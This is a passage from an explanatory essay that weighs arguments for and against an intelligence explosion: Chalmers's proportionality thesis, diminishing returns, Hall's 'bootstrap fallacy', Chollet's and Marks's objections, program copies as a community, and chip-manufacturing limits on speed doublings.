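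The machine would have to exceed all its designers working together with their tools, which is far harder than exceeding the single most intelligent human. Chalmers's definition has the same weakness, because it also compares the machine with that one person.

### How much each generation has to gain

Chalmers describes three steps. People first make a machine as intelligent as an average person. Soon afterwards there is a machine more intelligent than any person, which leads to one as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. He adds that a disaster, or a decision to stop, could interrupt the process at any point.

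The second step depends on how people make the first machine. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent results. Ordinary human reproduction produces intelligent beings but is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron may not be extendible either, because a better simulation only matches the original brain more closely. People can usually improve programs that they write or train, so he expects methods of that kind to lead to more intelligent machines.

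The third step needs what he calls the proportionality thesis. Let *G*(*x*) measure how good *x* is at some task, such as programming, and let *G*′(*x*) be the highest score of any system that *x* can create. Whenever *a* scores higher than *b*, the thesis requires:

*G*′(*a*) / *G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*)

Suppose people score 100 and can create a machine that scores 110. The machine is 10% better than people, so it must be able to create one at least 10% better than people can, with a score of at least 121. The next machine scores at least 133, and the 49th scores more than 10,000.

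The result is very different if each gain is half the one before. If people score 100 and the first machine is 10% better, the second is 5% better than the first, the third is 2.5% better than the second, and the scores keep rising but never reach 122. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. Both sequences begin with the same machine, so building one that improves on its designers does not show which sequence will follow.

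He thinks large gains are plausible because even small differences in ability between people seem to matter a great deal. He suggests that Turing's abilities were not vastly greater than an average person's, yet Turing helped to invent the computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This example shows that a slightly better designer can produce a much more valuable product. But the thesis requires the product to be a better designer than its maker, and the early computers could not design anything.

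The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Replacing a set of scores with their logarithms keeps every machine in the same order but turns steady 10% gains into equal small steps. A claim that intelligence will explode therefore means little without a specified scale. This is one reason Chalmers also states the argument for particular abilities. He then has to ask which other abilities would rise with programming ability, and he finds this more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

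AlphaZero shows that an ability can improve greatly without starting such a process. Playing against itself made it better at chess but not at designing learning programs. DeepMind's researchers designed its learning method, which stayed the same throughout training, just as von Neumann's U stays the same while D improves.

AlphaEvolve comes closer to Good's idea. It removed a few unnecessary bits from a circuit for Google's AI chips, which run language models like the one AlphaEvolve relies on. A better chip could therefore help produce a better AlphaEvolve. But this contribution is small, and the next improvement might be harder to find.

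### The bootstrap fallacy

Researchers tried for decades to build programs that would go on improving themselves, but the programs kept getting stuck. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that many people in the field had come to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". He mentions two programs by Douglas Lenat that came unusually close. AM proposed mathematical concepts, and Eurisko could also revise its own rules of thumb. Both made good progress at first and then stalled.

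Samuel's checkers program had a similar limit. It could reweigh and exchange the 38 features he had given it, but it could not invent new ones.

Hall, an American computer scientist, considers a further argument on the sceptics' side, that no animal we know of improves itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build an artificial chimpanzee. People learn quickly as children and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world.

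The other argument concerns bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations to others. Someone who sees 2, 4, 8 will probably expect 16, but the rule could be *n*² − *n* + 2, which gives 14. A learner with no preferences couldn't choose between the two. One that strongly prefers doubling will learn quickly where things double and do badly elsewhere. Every useful learner is therefore limited in some way.

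Hall replies that the failure of particular machines does not show that all machines must fail. That inference would also imply that evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, and that no machine can reproduce because no factory ever has, even though living cells do.

Hall's main evidence is the scientific community. A single scientist forgets things, grows old and may cling to the wrong idea for a lifetime. Other scientists have different biases, so the community can try many of them until one fits. Alfred Wegener proposed that continents move when most geologists thought otherwise, and geologists later accepted the idea. Hall sees no upper limit to what science can learn, and concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible because science is already an example of it.

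This answers the argument from bias well, because it explains how a group can escape a limit that applies to each member. But the group may still have a limit of its own. Science has kept advancing so far, but Eurisko also advanced in its early days before it stopped. Jones's patent data also suggest that inventors now need to work in larger teams and on narrower subjects to make progress. Some of science's growth has come from adding scientists rather than from each scientist getting better at science.

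Hall concluded from his example that self-improvement without limit would need a community of machines as able as research scientists, so it would take off more slowly than people feared. He also expected the first machines with human-level ability to work as secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That forecast now looks wrong, because programs such as AlphaEvolve can already write useful code, but his argument about needing a community does not depend on the forecast.

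### One brain or a civilisation

The software engineer François Chollet argued against Good by pointing to the importance of communities. In *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!*, Marks quotes Chollet's claim that no human brain, working "on its own", could design an intelligence greater than itself. Chollet thinks civilisation does the designing, with each person adding a little to what others have already built.

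Chollet's claim is a serious objection to Good's premise about "any man however clever", since beating one clever person is not the same as beating a civilisation. But the claim is weaker than it looks, because it is about what a brain can do "on its own". By Read's standard, no single brain has produced a pencil on its own either. The record shows how little people achieve without help, but a machine would not have to work without help, since it could read the same books as an engineer and order parts from the same factories.

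Marks, an American professor of engineering, adds that a computer cannot design a greater intelligence either, and that more computing power will not change this. He compares adding computing power to buying a bigger truck for a business that buys tomatoes at two dollars a pound and sells them for one. Marks argues that the simple machine Turing described in the 1930s could in principle do anything a modern computer does, so faster computers will not start having new ideas.

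In the story, every load loses money. But if each trial in a search makes a little progress, more trials help, as they did for NASA's antenna. The appeal to Turing's machine leaves out time, as does the claim that a person could have worked through a chess program by hand.

Civilisation cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not explain why people have one and chimpanzees do not. Hall notes that the two species have almost the same genes but that only people have used inventions to spread across the planet. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but by his account their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. He infers that our ancestors crossed a mental threshold much like the one Kelly supposed.

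The evidence for a threshold is indirect, since larger populations or better ways of sharing knowledge might also explain some of the difference. If Hall is right, a modest change in individual minds made a very large difference to what groups could do. Machines might matter a great deal by contributing something to civilisation that people cannot, even if no machine could outthink a whole civilisation.

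*Fund UberTool?* imagines an investor studying a business plan from a company called UberTool, and looks at how tools have improved one another in the past. Tools often do this in a loop. A better lathe might make a better steam engine, which drains a deeper mine, which yields cheaper iron for more lathes. The article observes that these bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and counts no more than three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

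Based on this record, anyone who finds a promising cycle of improvements should expect it to fade. But as many as three past cycles did not fade quickly, so the record does not rule out another.

### Whether many copies make a community

Training an engineer takes decades, but copying a program may take minutes. A thousand copies of a machine might match a thousand engineers even if one copy could not. It is then unclear whether to count the copies as one machine or as a civilisation.

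To find out whether a new machine is more capable than the one that designed it, we should compare equal numbers of copies on equal hardware. A thousand copies of the new program might outdo one copy of the old only because there are more of them. But to find out whether machines can design an improved successor, we should count all the copies that work on it, just as we would count all the engineers.

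Copies of a program would have one great advantage over people. If one copy learned a skill as hard to write down as building a TEA laser, people could transfer it to the others by duplicating the stored numbers. Intel needed years of discipline to get its factories to copy each other, and even then the match was much less exact.

Identical copies would also have the disadvantage of making the same mistakes. According to Hall, science advances because scientists disagree, and a thousand copies of one of Wegener's critics would all have rejected his theory that continents move. Designers could train the copies differently, but the more the copies differed, the harder it might be to transfer skills between them.

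Faster hardware is an alternative to running more copies of a program, and unlike extra copies, it also speeds up long calculations whose steps must be done in order. Hall expected computers to become about 1,000 times faster for the same price within ten years of the first program with human abilities. Such a program could then take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hall distinguished this speed from an ability to learn without limit. If a program has settled on a wrong idea, running faster may only help it defend that idea more quickly.

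### Waiting for the factory

Speed has its own version of Good's argument. Chalmers quotes a short one from 1996 by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and programs as capable as people then take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the same amount of work takes one year, and the next doubling takes six months. In years, the total is:

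2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

In the series, the speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers points out that physical laws would prevent this, and Yudkowsky later marked his article as obsolete. The series is still useful for showing what faster thinking can and cannot do.

It leaves out the time needed to make the chips. An advanced chip takes three or four months to manufacture, and designing it faster does not shorten that time. If every doubling needs a new chip that takes four months to make, the first ten doublings take about 7.3 years instead of just under four. After that, each doubling takes about four months, however little time the design requires.

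A doubling every four months would still be very fast, so the factory slows growth without preventing it. The actual delay would often be longer, because new chips sometimes need new manufacturing machines, and extreme-ultraviolet lithography took more than 30 years to develop. The factory would not delay software improvements, although testing them can also take time.

Von Neumann assumed that every part his constructor needed was already floating nearby. A computer's parts come from mines, refineries and lithography machines. For a computer to reproduce itself in his sense, starting from ores, the constructor would have to include much of the economy, making it far larger than the machine of millions of parts he had in mind.

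A computer can design its successor without manufacturing it, just as NVIDIA's engineers design chips they don't manufacture. The engineers' program for designing adders specified groupings that none of them had specified.

People and computers have in effect carried out this process together for decades. Faggin and Shima laid out the 4004 with draftsmen and paper, but Rubin's designers used software that ran on earlier chips. Each generation of chips has helped people design the next, and computers have gone from doing almost none of the work to doing nearly all of the drawing and much of the checking. People still choose what the chip is for and run the factories.
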